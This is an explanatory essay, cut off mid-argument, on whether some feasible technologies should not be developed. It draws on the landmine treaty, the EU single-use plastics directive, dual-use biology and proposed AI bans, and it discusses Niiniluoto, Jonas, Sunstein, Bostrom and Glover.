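# Should some technologies not be developed? The landmine treaty, single-use plastics and AI

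## What it means to limit a technology

People sometimes decide not to build, sell or use a technology even though they could. Most rules about technology deal with details, such as how well a car must brake, but a few ban a whole weapon or product. In 1997 governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, usually called the landmine treaty. In 2019 the European Union adopted *Directive (EU) 2019/904*, which bans single-use plastic straws, plates and cutlery from its market. More recently, researchers and campaigners have asked governments to pause or forbid the development of some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Their request rests on the claim that it can be wrong to develop a technology even when people know how to build it. People disagree about whether that claim is true and about what earlier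 bans can teach anyone who wants to act on it.

### Three separate questions

People debating limits on a technology often confuse the questions of whether it can be built, whether it is permissible to build it, and whether anyone can stop it from being built.

A technology is feasible if people can build it with the knowledge and resources they have now or can expect to have. A landmine is feasible because it takes little more than an explosive, a casing and a trigger that responds to a footstep.

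An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, but that does not mean anyone ought to do it. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) treat research meant to turn germs into weapons as feasible but impermissible, whether a state, a terrorist group or a lone scientist does it. They also distinguish morality from law. Laws against murder reflect a moral principle, but the law should not necessarily forbid every research practice that people rightly think immoral.

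Whether anyone can prevent a technology from being built is also a question of fact, about people and institutions. In *Bring on the Technology Bans*, Toyama (2019) contrasts nuclear weapons with hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Nuclear weapons take great resources to build, and a 1970 treaty has helped confine them to eight or nine countries, whereas thieves copied the hacking tools and shared them online.

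An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) concludes, without contradiction, that AI is dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. It is also a mistake to treat feasibility as the answer to every question. According to Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025), investors see that a future full of AI is possible, conclude that it is inevitable, and never ask whether it is desirable.

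History can also mislead here, because a technology that nobody built may simply have been a bad idea. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He grants that in some cases of abandoned technology, the people in charge thought the project unworkable or too expensive. Those cases are weak evidence about whether moral concern can stop a technology that looks worth having. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore collects a narrower set of cases, in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others.

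### Where a limit can fall

Between an idea and its everyday use a technology passes through several stages, and a limit can fall on any of them.

- Research produces new knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty aimed at AI systems that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it would forbid research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.
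- Development turns knowledge into a working technology. A state party to the landmine treaty (a country legally bound by it) undertakes not to develop anti-personnel mines, so its engineers may not work up a new model even if the army never orders one.
- Production makes the thing in quantity. The landmine treaty forbids this too, and states parties must report on how they are converting or closing their mine factories.
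- Stockpiling keeps the thing for later. Each state party has four years to destroy its stocks, apart from the few mines it needs for training people to find and clear them.
- Transfer passes the thing, or the knowledge behind it, to someone else. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", which the draft agreement on superintelligence cites as a precedent, an American company needs an export licence before it shares a controlled technology with a foreign person.
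- Sale puts the thing on the market. The European directive on plastics works mainly here.
- Use is what the buyer or owner does with it. In July 2019, as Toyama reports, Oakland became the third American city to bar its own departments from using facial recognition.

Some scientists have used the line between research and development to disclaim responsibility. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin said that cruise missiles were technology, not science, and that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians and engineers. Douglas (2014) doubts this division of responsibility in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Most people think that a firm selling chemicals should consider whether its customers will use them to make illegal drugs. Douglas argues that knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so the presumption should be that scientists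 consider its likely uses too. If Douglas is right, moral questions begin at the research stage, though it remains open whether legal limits should begin there.

### What form a limit can take

A prohibition, or ban, forbids an activity under all conditions, as in the landmine treaty's phrase "never under any circumstances". A restriction allows the activity only in some forms, amounts or settings, or makes it more expensive. Under the plastics directive, for example, companies may still sell drinks in single-use plastic bottles, but only if the design keeps the caps from becoming litter.

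A moratorium is a halt that is meant to end, either on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists the questions such a proposal leaves open: when the halt should start, how long it should last, which work it should cover, and which discoveries would justify ending it early or extending it. A ban raises some of these questions too, but a moratorium also needs clear terms for ending, because with vague ones it can become a permanent ban or lapse before anything has changed.

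Governments can also use prices. A charge on each plastic bag at the till leaves the bag legal and gives shoppers a reason to bring their own.

Professions also set limits. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing execution chambers and spaces for prolonged solitary confinement, after a campaign that began in 2003. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) gives the main objection to that rule, which is that if humane architects refuse the work, less humane ones will do it. A professional norm binds only the profession's members, but it can be stricter than the law. Sometimes conditions on funding reinforce it. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health drew up guidelines for genetic engineering. *Pathogen Security* recounts that these ruled out certain experiments at any institution taking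 federal funds for such work.

Limits on a technology differ in timing as well as form. Governments adopt a pre-emptive ban before the technology is in general use, as they did in 1995 with laser weapons designed to blind. The landmine treaty instead banned weapons already in use, which, according to its preamble, "kill or maim hundreds of people every week".

### What "banned" can mean

Because the stage and form of a limit vary independently, readers learn little from hearing that a technology "is banned" unless they know which activity the rule forbids and to whom.

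The landmine treaty is about as broad as such rules get. It covers the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and it forbids a state party to help anyone else do these things. But it defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to go off through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which leaves out mines meant for vehicles and, as Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator* points out, explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control. The treaty also leaves the chemistry of explosives open to everyone, and it gives its parties a right to exchange scientific and technological information about implementing it. Because it binds only states, a country needs its own law to reach individuals, such as the Canadian act, published by Department of Justice Canada, under which "no person shall" develop, produce or possess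 an anti-personnel mine.

People also call the plastics directive a ban. Its Article 5 obliges member states to prohibit the "placing on the market" of certain products, which means their first supply in a member state. The products listed in its annex include cotton bud sticks, cutlery, plates, straws and drink stirrers, with exceptions for medical devices. Article 5 does not stop a chemist from studying polymers, a company from developing a new plastic or a restaurant from using up plastic forks it already has. The law targets a set of throwaway products that turn up on beaches, and its preamble says that plastic "plays a useful role in the economy".

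Bans on facial recognition can be narrow. When a city bars its own departments from using the software, developers can still improve it and shops can still install it. Such limits are also easy to undo. Prospect notes that more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition by 2023, and that some had already reversed those limits.

A rule can also stop development and leave use alone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a ban on advanced AI research and development under which people would keep today's chatbots, but the chatbots would stop getting better. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that rules on how companies develop AI are necessary, but that governments also need to regulate how AI enters workplaces, schools and public services. Someone who supports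 "a ban on AI" might mean either proposal, and the two have almost no provisions in common.

### Dual use

Many technologies are described as dual-use, a term with two meanings. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the term to 1993 and a discussion of weapons of mass destruction. In arms control it still means that a technology has both civilian and military applications. In ethics it more often means that a technology can do both good and harm. Miller and Selgelid show that these meanings overlap but are not the same. An army that studies how a germ spreads through the air may want only to protect people from it, while a drug company that released a germ to sell the cure would do great harm for a purely commercial purpose. The ethical meaning fits the question of whether to develop a technology, because the answer depends on the technology's benefits and harms.

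Douglas sets three conditions for what he calls the dual-use problem: someone is considering a project or policy that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge in morally desirable and undesirable ways; and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Having two uses is not enough to create a moral problem, since kitchen knives have good and bad uses but don't pose one.

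The standard example comes from Australia, where mice periodically breed out of control. Scientists there tried to make an infectious contraceptive for mice by splicing a gene that helps regulate the immune system into a mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed naturally resistant and vaccinated mice, and the scientists published the result in 2001. As Miller and Selgelid explain, the worry was that the same step might produce a smallpox virus able to overcome vaccination, and that the technique was in ordinary textbooks. The smallpox virus itself, however, officially exists in only two secure facilities.

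Dual use makes a limit on development harder to justify than a limit on use. A law about use can punish the release of a virus and leave pest control alone. A limit on development applies before anyone has used the technology for either purpose, so it removes the benefits along with the harms. Its supporters must show that the harms outweigh everything people would lose, not just that the harmful use is wrong, and they must do so before anyone has seen the technology at work. The mousepox team did not foresee its result, so a rule against making viruses deadlier would not obviously have covered the project when it began.

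Some rule-makers try to get round this by naming a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same bacterium can therefore be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. But it is difficult to tell the purposes apart, because scientists preparing a defence against a germ weapon need the same knowledge as someone making one. Both need to know how the germ infects people, how it evades the immune system and how an attacker might disperse it. Miller and Selgelid add that the convention has no organisation to check what states are doing.

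In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that any separation of useful from harmful subjects in technology "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". On his view, a limit on one dangerous branch would fail unless it extended to all the neighbouring ones. But limits on use come late. Toyama argues that a digital tool is particularly hard to call back once it has spread, and he would have companies seek permission before they release one.

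### Why landmines and single-use plastics serve as precedents

Landmines and single-use plastics were cheap, in mass use and valued by some people when governments began to restrict them. They are natural examples to raise against the claim that people never give up a useful technology.

The landmine example appeals especially to campaigners because the movement against mines began outside government. Mondaq's article treats the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a road map for groups that want to influence AI. The article also suggests that armies probably gave up mines mainly because their military needs had changed. If so, the case is weaker evidence that moral pressure can stop a technology.

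Plastics are a different case because the harm is an unintended result of ordinary use on a vast scale. The European Union's directive restricts products largely according to whether they have substitutes, meaning other ways to get most of the same benefit. It requires a ban on the sale of products with affordable, readily available substitutes, and generally asks member states to reduce consumption of the others.

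Lawmakers could measure the harm from landmines and single-use plastics before they acted. They had the weekly toll of mine victims and surveys in which plastic made up 80 to 85% of the litter on European beaches. Nobody can produce such figures for an AI capability that no system yet has, and a rule against developing it would be a pre-emptive ban. Closer comparisons in that respect are blinding lasers, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and mirror bacteria (hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

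## Why being able to build something does not make it permissible

Some people hold that we ought to build whatever we can build. Philosophers call this idea the technological imperative. Its best-known slogan, "can implies ought", goes back to Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish American planner who rejected the idea. He worked at the System Development Corporation, a software and military research company in California, and put the slogan in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology* (1967). Ozbekhan wanted planners to settle their norms first and then assess what was feasible in light of them. *The Triumph of Technology* presents this order as a way to free policy-making from expediency.

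A year later the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm named the same idea as one of two principles of the modern technological system. According to Biancoli (1988), Fromm's two principles were that people must make anything that is technologically possible and that they must maximise efficiency and production. Biancoli calls both foreign to human needs.

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto argued in 1990 that the slogan is also invalid reasoning, and he restated the argument in *Assessing Value-Laden Technology* (2024). He starts from the kind of knowledge that applied scientists produce, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called a technical norm. A technical norm has the form "if you want A, and you think you are in situation B, you ought to do X". Suppose an engineer finds that a bridge on steel piles will carry lorries across a soft riverbed. The norm is that if you want lorries to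 cross, and the bed is soft, you ought to sink steel piles. The engineer can use load tests to check whether the piles will hold, but not to establish that the town should want lorries to cross.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineers show that X is feasible and that it would bring about A.
2. It follows that anyone who wants A has a reason to do X.
3. To conclude that we ought to do X, we need another premise: that A is worth wanting, and worth what X would cost.
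4. That premise is a value judgement, and the feasibility of X gives no support to it.
5. Someone can therefore accept all of the engineering and still refuse to build.

Niiniluoto thinks people overlook this because speakers usually leave out the value premise, which makes a conditional recommendation sound like a command. "We must adopt this or fall behind" is a command only for people who want to be ahead. Some aims, such as curing a disease, are so widely shared that the premise seems too obvious to mention. Even then, the reason to build is the value of the cure, and people can still ask about side effects or look for another way to get it.

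David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are does not by itself show how they ought to be. By the same reasoning, being able to build a technology does not by itself make building it permissible. Some philosophers disagree with Hume and think that facts about human flourishing settle what people should do. Even on their view, knowing how to build something would not be enough, because it is not a fact about flourishing.

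Niiniluoto calls naive belief in human control of technology an illusion, because technology is a social system with coercive power over its members. An office worker who refuses to use email, for example, may lose her job. But that threat concerns only the consequences of refusing, and she can still judge that her employer's practice is a bad one.

### Can, may and ought

The claim that we may build whatever we can build is weaker than the claim that we must, but it is still false. Everyone who has committed a murder was able to commit it. If ability implied permission, every murder would have been permissible, and so would every other wrong that anyone has done. The inference might sound plausible because English speakers use "can" for both ability and permission, as when a child asks whether she can leave the table.

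If "can implies may" is false, so is "can implies ought", because people may do whatever they ought to do. "Can implies ought" also leads to duties that nobody could fulfil. Suppose a country has enough uranium to build either a power reactor or a bomb, but not both. It can build each one, so it ought to build each one. That means it ought to build both, which is impossible.

Immanuel Kant's principle "ought implies can" holds that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A doctor has no duty to cure a patient whom no treatment can save. If researchers invent a treatment, the doctor loses that excuse and may well have a duty to offer it. New technology can therefore change what people ought to do. But ability is only a necessary condition of a duty, so the principle does not imply that people ought to do whatever they can.

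### The presumption in favour of innovation

Few people would defend the slogan once they saw it spelled out like this. A similar but more reasonable view is that people may develop a new technology unless someone can give a good enough reason why they shouldn't. This presumption in favour of innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the work.

One argument for the presumption is that people should be free to act, including to invent, without first justifying themselves. Niiniluoto adds that tools increase what he calls positive freedom, because they open up new possibilities for action. The other argument is that new technology can be expected to bring benefits. Technology has made many countries rich, and inventors are often poor judges of what their inventions will be good for. If governments had demanded proof of benefit in advance, they would probably have blocked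 many useful inventions.

The presumption survives Niiniluoto's objection because its supporters openly state their premises that freedom and welfare are good. It therefore gives way when freedom or welfare counts against a technology. Niiniluoto also says that an increase in freedom may be good or bad relative to human values. The liberty argument works best for people who risk their own lives and property. The benefit argument generalises from past technologies, so it offers little reassurance about one whose worst outcome would be unprecedented. People also foresee harms as poorly as benefits, as Niiniluoto points out that no one could foresee the social consequences of steam engines, cars, plastic or computers.

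A strong enough reason can therefore overturn the presumption. The most common reasons are that the technology has no permissible use, that its expected harm is greater than its expected benefit, that the harm is irreversible, and that the risk falls on people who have not consented to it.

### No permissible use

In *On Genies and Bottles* (2009), Koepsell imagines a physicist who wakes from a dream with a way to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The physicist realises that the idea is useful only for offensive thermonuclear weapons and that someone else will eventually find it, perhaps in five years. Koepsell asks whether scientists have a duty to refuse to investigate things "whose only or best uses are to cause harms".

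If every use of a thing would be wrong, there is no permissible benefit to justify making it, and the freedom to invent does not include the freedom to equip people only for wrongdoing. Koepsell's fictional example is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of water that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches, including the water inside living things.

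Real technologies rarely fit this description. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb would say that deterrence is a permissible use, since a state can keep the bomb to prevent attacks without ever firing it. Even ice-nine is first proposed in the novel as a way to spare marines from fighting in mud, after a general complains about it. Koepsell's words "or best" allow for this, because they also cover a technology whose harmless uses are trivial compared with its harmful ones. But anyone who relies on those words is already comparing harms with benefits.

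### More expected harm than benefit

In the essay *Objectively evil technology*, the risk researcher Anders Sandberg responds to a journalist's list of ten technologies that should never exist, including weaponised germs, machines that can suffer and virtual prisons. Sandberg suggests that a technology is wrong to develop if, without "commensurate benefits", it predictably either substantially increases existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) or significantly increases death and suffering.

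The condition about benefits matters because the amount of harm is a poor guide by itself. Sandberg puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year and observes that people may still think cars are worth it. Landmines kill far fewer people, but he thinks a case can be made against them because their benefits are so much smaller.

Sandberg also concludes that a technology can be wrong even if its designer meant no harm, because judging only by intention would let designers off too easily. Richard Gatling said he invented his machine gun to reduce the size of armies and so the number of deaths. Joseph Guillotin believed his machine would reduce suffering, and perhaps it did, but it also led to many more executions.

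To apply such a test, people have to decide what counts as a benefit or a harm. Niiniluoto proposes a formula for technology assessment, TA = 6E + S. The six Es are effectiveness, economy, esthetics, ergonomy (the health of the user), ecology and ethics, and S is the effect on society. The formula is a checklist, since there is no common unit for adding beauty to public health. It helps assessors avoid looking only at effectiveness and profit, the standard criteria for "good" technology, because a product can meet both and still do badly on the other five.

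The balance of harms and benefits can also change over time. Sandberg notes that a dangerous technology may become acceptable if people put a safeguard in place before the technology arrives. Where they have a realistic chance of doing so, the balance supports a moratorium until the safeguard exists rather than a permanent ban.

### Irreversible harm

A comparison of expected harm and benefit can favour a technology and still miss something. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 5,000, in whatever units people use to measure how good or bad an outcome is. Its expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

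0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 99 − 50 = +49

If people can recover from the loss and take many gambles like this one, it makes sense to accept it. Over 1,000 such projects, they can expect about 990 gains, worth 99,000 in total, and about 10 losses, totaling 50,000.

Now suppose the loss is irreversible and ends everything that would have come after it. The chance of surviving two such gambles is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. After 69 gambles it is about 50%, and after 100 it is about 37%. A society that accepts every gamble of this kind will almost certainly lose eventually, even though each one looked favourable.

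A defender of expected value can reply that if the loss would end everything that comes after, 5,000 is the wrong number, and the calculation should include all the later gains that people would forgo. On this view, an irreversible harm is a very large harm. That seems right in principle, but the result then depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check. Even with the original numbers, the expected value falls to zero when the chance of disaster is just under 2%, and at 2% it is 98 − 100, or −2. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in a technology that does not exist yet, and if the harm is irreversible, they cannot correct the estimate after the first failure.

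Waiting, by contrast, usually keeps the choice open, because a society that declines to build something this year can build it next year. This is an advantage of restraint, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when people die for lack of a new medicine. Both sides could appeal to irreversibility in the argument over the last stocks of smallpox virus. After a worldwide campaign eradicated the disease by 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples, officially for research. Some scientists wanted to destroy them, others wanted to keep studying the virus, and a few objected on moral grounds to wiping out a species. Destroying the samples would have been irreversible, but the consequences of keeping them might be too. Koepsell cites evidence, including statements by Boris Yeltsin, that the Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon, and he believes that some of the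 virus has since left at least one of the two official stores.

### Risk imposed without consent

If the developer collects the 100 in the same gamble and other people bear the loss of 5,000, the developer's expected gain is 99 and everyone else's expected loss is 50. The total is still +49, but it doesn't show who gains and who loses. The people who stand to lose have no reason of their own to accept the gamble, and nobody has asked them.

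If the loss were only money, the developer could buy the neighbours insurance for 50, still expect to gain 49, and give nobody much to complain about. But insurance cannot make good a death or the extinction of a species. A gamble with an expected value of +49 may therefore be impermissible when the loss is irreversible and falls on someone else, though the objection is weaker if only one of these conditions holds.

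Medicine has had rules about imposed risk for decades. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine by trying to infect a child, without consent or earlier animal studies. The vaccine worked and saved many lives, but Koepsell judges Jenner's ethics "clearly wanting". After Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code set rules for research on human beings. The Belmont Report later established respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for such research in the United States. Review boards now check experiments on people against principles like these. But Koepsell points out that no such board has to approve a project that has no human subjects but puts whole populations at risk. He would extend the principles to research that affects humanity as a whole.

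However, consent can't be an absolute requirement. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. Driving is probably tolerable because the risk from any one driver is small, most pedestrians also benefit from cars, and voters can change the traffic laws. These reasons don't justify a large risk that benefits only a few people or falls on people who have no say. Future generations have the least protection because they cannot vote, sue or object.

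### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made people who live far away or in the future a central concern of ethics. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that older moral rules such as "love thy neighbor" fitted a world in which actions affected people living at the same time and usually in the same place. Nature seemed too large to damage. Jonas quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which people plough the earth year after year and it remains "unwearied". Under those conditions, nobody blamed a well-meaning person for distant consequences that no one could have predicted.

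Jonas claims that technology has changed human action in three ways. Its effects now spread across the planet and far into the future. Many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later people act in a very different situation from earlier ones, and past experience is no longer a guide. He concludes that ethics needs a new imperative, and one of his several versions is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Kant's test was whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act as he does. Jonas observes that this test does not rule out sacrificing later people for the happiness of present ones, because wanting that involves no contradiction. He addresses his imperative mainly to public policy, since a single person's choices rarely have effects on this scale.

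Jonas applies the argument beyond weapons and pollution. One of his examples is a medical treatment that greatly extends life. If people lived much longer, births would have to fall to match, and the world would have fewer young people. He does not claim to know whether that would be worse. He argues that nobody has ever had to choose how long human beings should live, and that good intentions are not enough to decide it.

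Jonas argues that people can now do more than they can predict. They have a duty to find out what their actions will cause, but they can never fully carry it out, so ignorance itself becomes "a reason for responsible restraint". It follows that when experts disagree about a technology with such high stakes, policy-makers should give more weight to the worse forecast, even if they do not think it the more probable one. Jonas calls this rule the "prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis" in *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

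Sandberg would partly disagree. He holds that it is not immoral to develop a technology whose bad effects were unpredictable, although developers must think carefully about how people might use it. Jonas holds that ignorance is no longer an excuse. They disagree less than they seem to, because blame and permission are different matters. An inventor who could not have known about a specific harm may deserve no blame for it. But if she knows in advance that she cannot predict the effects, and that they could be vast and permanent, she has a reason to hold back.

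Jonas also needs to show that people have a duty to keep humanity in existence, and his critics doubt that he succeeds. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, finds Jonas's argument for that duty untenable but believes there is a better one. He argues that if a moral principle binds people, they must also preserve whatever the principle needs in order to apply, including human beings. Without such a duty, he warns, people obliged to leave future generations a decent world could escape that obligation by depleting the world so badly that no future generations were ever born.

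Tiarsmith's repair is open to doubt, because a duty can bind everyone it applies to without requiring that any such people exist. For example, people ought to keep their promises, but that doesn't mean they must make sure someone always goes on making promises. Still, much of the case for restraint does not depend on this dispute. A technology that caused human extinction would normally do so by killing people who are already alive, which is objectionable whatever we owe to future generations.

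### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Jonas's rule is related to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because there are serious risks on every side. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves other patients untreated. A government that refuses nuclear power avoids the risk of a reactor accident but may burn more coal instead. Sunstein suspects that people find the principle helpful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They tend to notice the dangers of a new drug more readily than those of the disease they already live with.

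This objection is decisive against the strong form of the precautionary principle. Defenders of precaution reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic harm, a limit that Sunstein himself accepts in some form. They would leave ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis, and give extra weight to the worst case only when one option carries a realistic chance of catastrophe and the alternatives do not. Going without a slightly better pesticide is a loss but not a catastrophe, so the limited principle does not rule out every option. Jonas's rule is already limited in roughly this way, because it concerns the survival of humanity and not every possible injury.

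The limited principle still leaves two difficulties. The first is how likely a catastrophe has to be before it counts, since someone with enough imagination can attach a disaster to almost any invention. The second is how to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefits. Sandberg raises the case of a physics experiment that has a tiny chance of destroying everything but promises knowledge that humanity would keep for ever. Someone whose priority is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids disaster would give that knowledge little or no weight, which others would think absurd.

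The other difficulty is that developing a technology and declining it may both risk catastrophe. Sandberg imagines a global surveillance state, which might be a decent defence against people who build biological weapons but could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove. He also asks whether halving the risk from nuclear and biological weapons would be worth doubling the risk from superintelligent AI. Sunstein's objection applies fully in cases like these, and people have to estimate both risks and compare them. The limited principle therefore helps most where only developing the technology risks catastrophe, and declining it means losing only a moderate benefit or one that a substitute can mostly provide.

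### Is technology neutral?

All four grounds assume that making a technology can itself be wrong, which many people deny. According to the neutrality thesis, only the uses of a tool are right or wrong, so someone who fires a gun may be guilty but its designer is not. Roger Guillemin took a similar view of science and left the misuse of knowledge to politicians and engineers. Koepsell quotes Vonnegut's remark that the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, the model for the inventor of ice-nine, was "absolutely indifferent to the uses" others might make of his discoveries.

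The thesis is partly true. A gun has no intentions and deserves no blame, and people can use most objects in several ways. Niiniluoto also insists on separating facts about an object from judgements of its value. The power of a car's engine, like the colour of a bird, is a fact whatever anyone thinks of cars.

But Niiniluoto does not conclude that technology is neutral. Designers choose an artefact's properties to serve an intended function. A landmine, for example, is designed so that a footstep sets it off. Judging the design therefore means judging its designers' choices. Even if an object is neutral, it does not follow that its makers are blameless, because designing and distributing it are human acts with foreseeable consequences. People who sell a burglar a key to their neighbour's house cannot defend themselves by saying that keys are neutral.

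Design also affects what users do. Psychologists and designers call the actions that an object makes easy its affordances. Reuse is an affordance of an ordinary syringe, because a nurse who is short of supplies can fill it again, and reused needles spread disease. Some manufacturers make syringes that lock after one injection, so the same nurse, with the same drug and the same temptation to save money, can't reuse them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Don Ihde developed the view that technology mediates between humans and the world, and Peter-Paul Verbeek extended that view to morality. On this account, designers influence moral choices whether or not they mean to.

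A supporter of neutrality can answer that affordances do not force anyone to act, and that users remain responsible for what they do. That is correct, but the designer can be at fault too. How much she is at fault depends on how easily she could have foreseen the harmful use, how much easier she made it, and whether a safer design would have served the legitimate uses equally well. By that standard, the maker of an ordinary hammer bears little blame for murders committed with it.

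The neutrality thesis is least convincing when technology causes harm without being misused. Tiarsmith observes that the everyday use of seemingly benign technology may threaten humanity's future as much as any weapon. Millions of people drive to work for good reasons, using their cars as the manufacturers intended, and together they warm the climate. None of them misuses a car, so the neutrality thesis, under which only particular uses can be at fault, cannot explain what went wrong.

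## The objection that it will be built anyway

Someone can agree that a technology would be wrong to build and still see no point in saying so, because somebody will build it anyway. The fertility researcher Panayiotis Zavos told the US Congress that the development of human cloning was "inevitable". Such a claim may be a prediction or an excuse.

The inevitability claim is a prediction that people will build a feasible technology sooner or later, whatever anyone decides. The replaceability argument is an excuse for building something harmful, on the grounds that someone else would build it if I didn't, so my building it makes no difference.

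An outcome can be inevitable without the people who cause it being replaceable, and vice versa. Someone will almost certainly commit a murder in London this year, but that doesn't mean a stranger would have killed the same victim if the murderer had stayed at home. Suppose two firms bid to build a dam that will flood a village. If one withdraws, the other will get the contract, so each firm is replaceable. The dam is still not inevitable, because the government could cancel it.

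A technology can be wrong to develop even if someone will develop it anyway. CBHD, an American centre for Christian bioethics, replied to Zavos that terrorism is inevitable too, and terrorists are still to blame for it. *‘But it will happen anyway’*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argues that people who find a practice abhorrent need not change their minds just because others will come to accept it. But the post also gives two reasons to take the remark seriously. Campaigners who cannot stop a moderately wrong technology may do more good by making it less harmful. They might also be mistaken, since people once condemned many practices that almost everyone now considers innocent. The second reason is stronger against critics who find a technology unnatural than against those who expect it to kill people.

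### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes an unusually careful version of the inevitability claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

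The conjecture applies only if research continues. It concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines. Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone can build it yet.

He reasons that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds the obvious route to it, researchers may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and knowledge may make the obvious route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

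Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however hard people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while they carry on with science in general. A ban that lasted for ever would be a counterexample of the second kind, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

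In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds the conjecture false if taken literally. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this an uninteresting complaint, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. That somebody might be one person or a small group, and Sandberg thinks that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread over time.

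One of his examples shows that "eventually" can mean a very long time. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The case fits the conjecture, but people went without the machine for a century and a half.

The conjecture also leaves open who gets a capability first and what safeguards exist by then. Bostrom says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures in place when they do, people's choices, and chance. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it. Sandberg thinks people could have developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

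Sandberg therefore recommends differential technology development, speeding up technologies that reduce risks and delaying those that increase them. If people will invent both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it, they have good reason to want the vaccine first. So limiting work on the virus could be worthwhile even if the limit were certain to fail eventually.

After reviewing attempts to control technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons, Sandberg concludes that "none of the bans have been watertight". He expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, despite attempts to ban them. But a ban that some people evade can still achieve most of its purpose. Canada's ban on margarine, which owed much to dairy lobbying, lasted more than sixty years before ending in 1949. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of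 Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg considers that restriction a success, though only because so few people want the technology. CBHD had conceded that someone might clone a human being, but it denied that cloning would inevitably become routine, attract federal research money or yield patents, and it hoped a ban would prevent those outcomes.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined replaceability in a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. A chemist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but expects someone else to take the job if she turns it down. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that taking the job is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But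 he objects that people believe this about their actions far more often than it is true.

Suppose a weapon will cause 1,000 deaths if anyone builds it, and there is a 90% chance that another builder will make it if the first refuses. Refusing lowers the expected number of deaths from 1,000 to 0.9 × 1,000, or 900. That saves 100 lives in expectation, even though the weapon will probably be built anyway.

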